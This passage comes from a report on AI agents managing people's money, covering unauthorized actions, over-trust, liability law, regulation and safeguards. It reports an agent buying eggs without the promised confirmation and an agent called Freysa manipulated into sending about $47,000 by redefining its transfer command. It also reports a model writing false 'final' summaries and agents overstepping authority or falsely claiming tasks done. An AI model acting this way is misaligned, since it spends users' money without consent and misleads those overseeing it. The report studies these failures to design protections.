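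A financial platform can use the same methods to sell funds, although none of these experiments involved fund sales. Suppose a platform lists its own fund first, and the agent buys it with the saver's $10,000. If the fund earns 5.5% a year before a 1.5% annual fee, she will have about $14,800 after ten years. With a 0.2% fee, she would have about $16,800.

A person who delegates can protect herself to some extent by telling the agent what matters to her. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the models' choices barely changed. But when told what the user preferred, the models followed that preference and largely ignored everything else. An agent told only to minimize fees might therefore buy a low-fee fund that is far too risky for her.

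### Actions without authority

In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs near him. It ordered a dozen for delivery and charged his card $31 without asking. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before a purchase, and it acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

Other people can also get an agent to break its instructions. In November 2024, the makers of an agent called Freysa put it in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to give the money away. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to persuade it to do so. The 482nd message succeeded by redefining the agent's command for sending money as a command for receiving it, and Freysa transferred about $47,000. This was a game in which players knew they were meant to attack the agent, but a saver's agent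 may also read web pages and emails from people who want her money.

Mistakes like these can be hard to undo. A shop may take back a product, but a share sold by mistake has to be bought back at the new price, and the sale may be taxable. Cryptocurrency transfers generally can't be reversed without the recipient's cooperation.

It is hard to say how often agents exceed their authority. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts in online communities about AI and found 4,367 about an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds, including overstepping authority and falsely claiming to have done something. Most of the posts were about programming, and people are more likely to write about unusual failures, so the posts can't provide a rate for financial agents. Mittal and colleagues also cite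 research in which users regretted delegating to an agent that had overstepped its authority, even though they rated its work as successful.

### Too much trust

A short trial can make an unreliable agent look safe. Suppose one in every 100 of an agent's orders is wrong. The first 20 orders have an 82% chance of all being correct, which may lead the client to stop checking. The next 250 orders have a 92% chance of including at least one mistake.

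Clients may also find the most serious mistakes the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents about different kinds of failure, and the kinds they rated most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who had not. This may be partly because anyone who had the failure without noticing it would have said they had never experienced it.

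A client cannot reliably check an agent by reading its explanations. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played slot machines as characters in different economic circumstances and described its feelings and level of risk. Its risk scores did not match the size of its bets as one would expect. In one *KellyBench* run, Kimi K2.5 wrote six "final" summaries of a season that was still going on. A client who read any of them would have thought the betting was over.

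People may also put too much trust in an assistant that works for the seller. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants chose e-books. An AI that tried to persuade them in conversation sold many more sponsored books than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could later exchange the book for $1, there was no significant sign that those the AI had persuaded valued their books less. The experiments show that a conversation can steer people, but not that it left them worse off.

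All this is indirect evidence about financial agents. A direct test would give clients an agent that sometimes makes a costly mistake and measure how often they catch it.

### Who answers for a loss

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) states that there is no global consensus on who is to blame when an agent makes a poor decision for someone. Financial law is clearer when a regulated firm uses software to give advice, because the firm's duties to its client stay the same.

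In the United States, investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confirmed in 2017 that this duty applies to automated advisers. Brokers have a narrower duty under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. When they recommend an investment to an ordinary customer, they must have good reason to believe that it is in the customer's best interest, given the customer's finances, goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk.

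European Union rules require a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio to assess the client's knowledge, goals, attitude to risk and ability to bear losses, and to recommend only what suits her. A 2017 regulation adds that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment. The United Kingdom kept this principle after leaving the EU. Since 2023, its Consumer Duty has also required firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to ordinary customers.

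These rules would probably protect the saver if a firm's own agent invested her deposit in a risky fund without asking what the money was for. They would protect her much less if she connected a general-purpose model to her account and told it to "invest this sensibly". A broker that only carries out the agent's orders makes no recommendation, so the American best-interest duty doesn't apply to it. EU firms can carry out a client's orders for simple products, such as listed shares, without checking whether the products suit the client. The model's developer may have given her something that looks like personal advice, but it is unsettled whether the law treats the developer as an investment adviser.

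The ready-made agents that Robinhood now offers fall between these cases. The more an agent selects investments for a customer, the more it looks like a source of recommendations, whatever the broker calls it. A court or regulator would have to examine how the agent works and what the customer agreed to.

Contract law and credit card law may not protect a customer whose agent buys the wrong thing. Nearly all American states have a law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the contract. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but it doesn't count use by someone who had actual or apparent authority. If the customer gave the agent her card, the card company could argue that she had authorized the purchase.

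It is harder for a company to blame its own software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, the case involved a customer who relied on the airline's chatbot, not one who sent his own agent to buy the ticket.

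In *Quoine v B2C2*, a case decided in 2020, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. This approach will be harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that determines its trades.

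### What regulators say about agents and tests

In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warned that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms consider human oversight, records of what agents do and limits on their actions, but it added no new duties.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it would rely on existing rules for AI and did not plan to write new ones. It also started a voluntary program in which firms can test AI systems in live markets with its support. In January 2026, it opened a review of how AI, including agents, could change financial services for consumers. That month, a parliamentary committee asked the FCA for clearer guidance on how consumer protection applies to AI and on which senior managers are accountable for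 any harm.

Some existing rules and guidance call for tests that differ from the experiments in the earlier sections. Under EU suitability guidelines, firms should test the algorithms behind automated advice and document the results, and SEC staff asked automated advisers in 2017 guidance to consider similar steps. Such a test might check whether the software gives a cautious client a cautious portfolio. Neither document calls for using lotteries to measure an agent's own attitude to risk, or for checking how it reacts to a sponsored fund. The EU's AI Act requires testing of high-risk systems. Its list of such systems includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice.

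The SEC came closer in 2023, when it proposed that brokers and advisers test predictive technology for conflicts of interest before using it and again after any major change. The rule could have required a firm to check whether an agent favored the firm's own funds. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The certificates that Chen and colleagues propose would go further than any of these rules, because the certificates depend on an agent's choices in experiments.

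### Which safeguards help

Brokers already offer spending limits, approval steps and automatic stops. Each safeguard helps with some of the four risks more than with others:

| Safeguard | Betting after losses | Sellers' cues | Actions without authority | Too much trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total losses or spending | Caps the damage | Caps the damage | Caps the damage | Limits the cost of unnoticed mistakes |
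| Approval of large or irreversible steps | Misses a series of small bets | Weak if the client sees only the agent's choice | Strong | Weak if she approves everything |
| Log of actions | Shows the pattern afterwards | Helps if it includes rejected options | Shows what happened and on whose instruction | Helps only if someone reads it |
| New test after a model update | Strong | Strong | Partial | Shows when an old record no longer applies |

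A limit on each transaction is weaker than a limit on total losses. In Lee and colleagues' slot machine, lowering the maximum bet from $70 to $10 reduced GPT-4.1 mini's bankruptcies from 56% to 12% when the model could choose its bets. But an agent that made 50 bets of $10 would still lose $50 on average. If the account blocked all betting after a loss of $20, the agent could not lose much more than that, however many bets it tried to make.

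The account must enforce the limit, because an agent may change a limit it sets for itself. Telling a model about the danger helps but is less reliable. When Lee and colleagues told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping was best, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, but Llama 3.1's fell only from 82% to 47%.

Approval works best when the payment system also enforces it. Operator was meant to ask before buying the eggs, but the purchase went through without approval. To help clients notice when sellers' cues have swayed the agent, the approval screen should show the total fees and at least one cheaper alternative, which the broker could select by a fixed rule. A client who sees only "Buy Fund A?" can't tell that the agent ignored a better fund lower on the page.

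A client who had to approve every small order would soon tire of it and might stop reading the requests. It makes more sense to ask her about a few important decisions, such as moving more than a tenth of her savings, borrowing, or sending money to a new recipient. The broker should also add up small orders, so that an agent can't get around the threshold by splitting a large purchase.

A useful log records the model version, the client's instruction, the options the agent saw and the order it placed. Without the instruction and the version, it may be impossible to tell whether the client, the developer or the broker caused a loss. When the developer updates the model, the broker could lower the agent's limits until the new version has passed the same tests as the old one.

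### What an experiment could detect beforehand

Economic experiments are well suited to detecting loss chasing. An evaluator could have an agent make a series of investments with known odds, then compare its choices after early losses with its choices after early gains. Because an agent may reasonably choose differently when it has less money, the evaluator should include runs that reach the same balance through losses and through gains. If an agent with $80 bets more after falling from $100 than after rising from $60, its past losses are affecting its decision.

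Experiments can also detect whether sellers sway an agent, as *CAVEAT* did with its neutral shop. To test a financial agent, the evaluator would offer it the same funds twice and change only which one the platform promotes. The difference in fees between the agent's two choices would show what the promotion cost the client.

Exceeding authority is harder to test for, because it may be rare and depend on an unusual situation. A lottery task gives an agent no chance to overstep, but a simulated account does if it includes a forbidden payment that would help the agent finish its task. Even then, 300 runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in those situations is below about 1%, so a broker with a million customers could still see thousands of failures.

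Testing the agent alone cannot detect misplaced trust, because that trust also depends on the client. Researchers would have to have people supervise an agent in a practice account where one order in 50 is clearly wrong, such as buying a fund that the client had ruled out. They could pay participants according to the final balance and vary how many orders each has to approve. If people approve most of the wrong orders, the broker needs to reject such orders automatically, because the client's approval would offer little protection.
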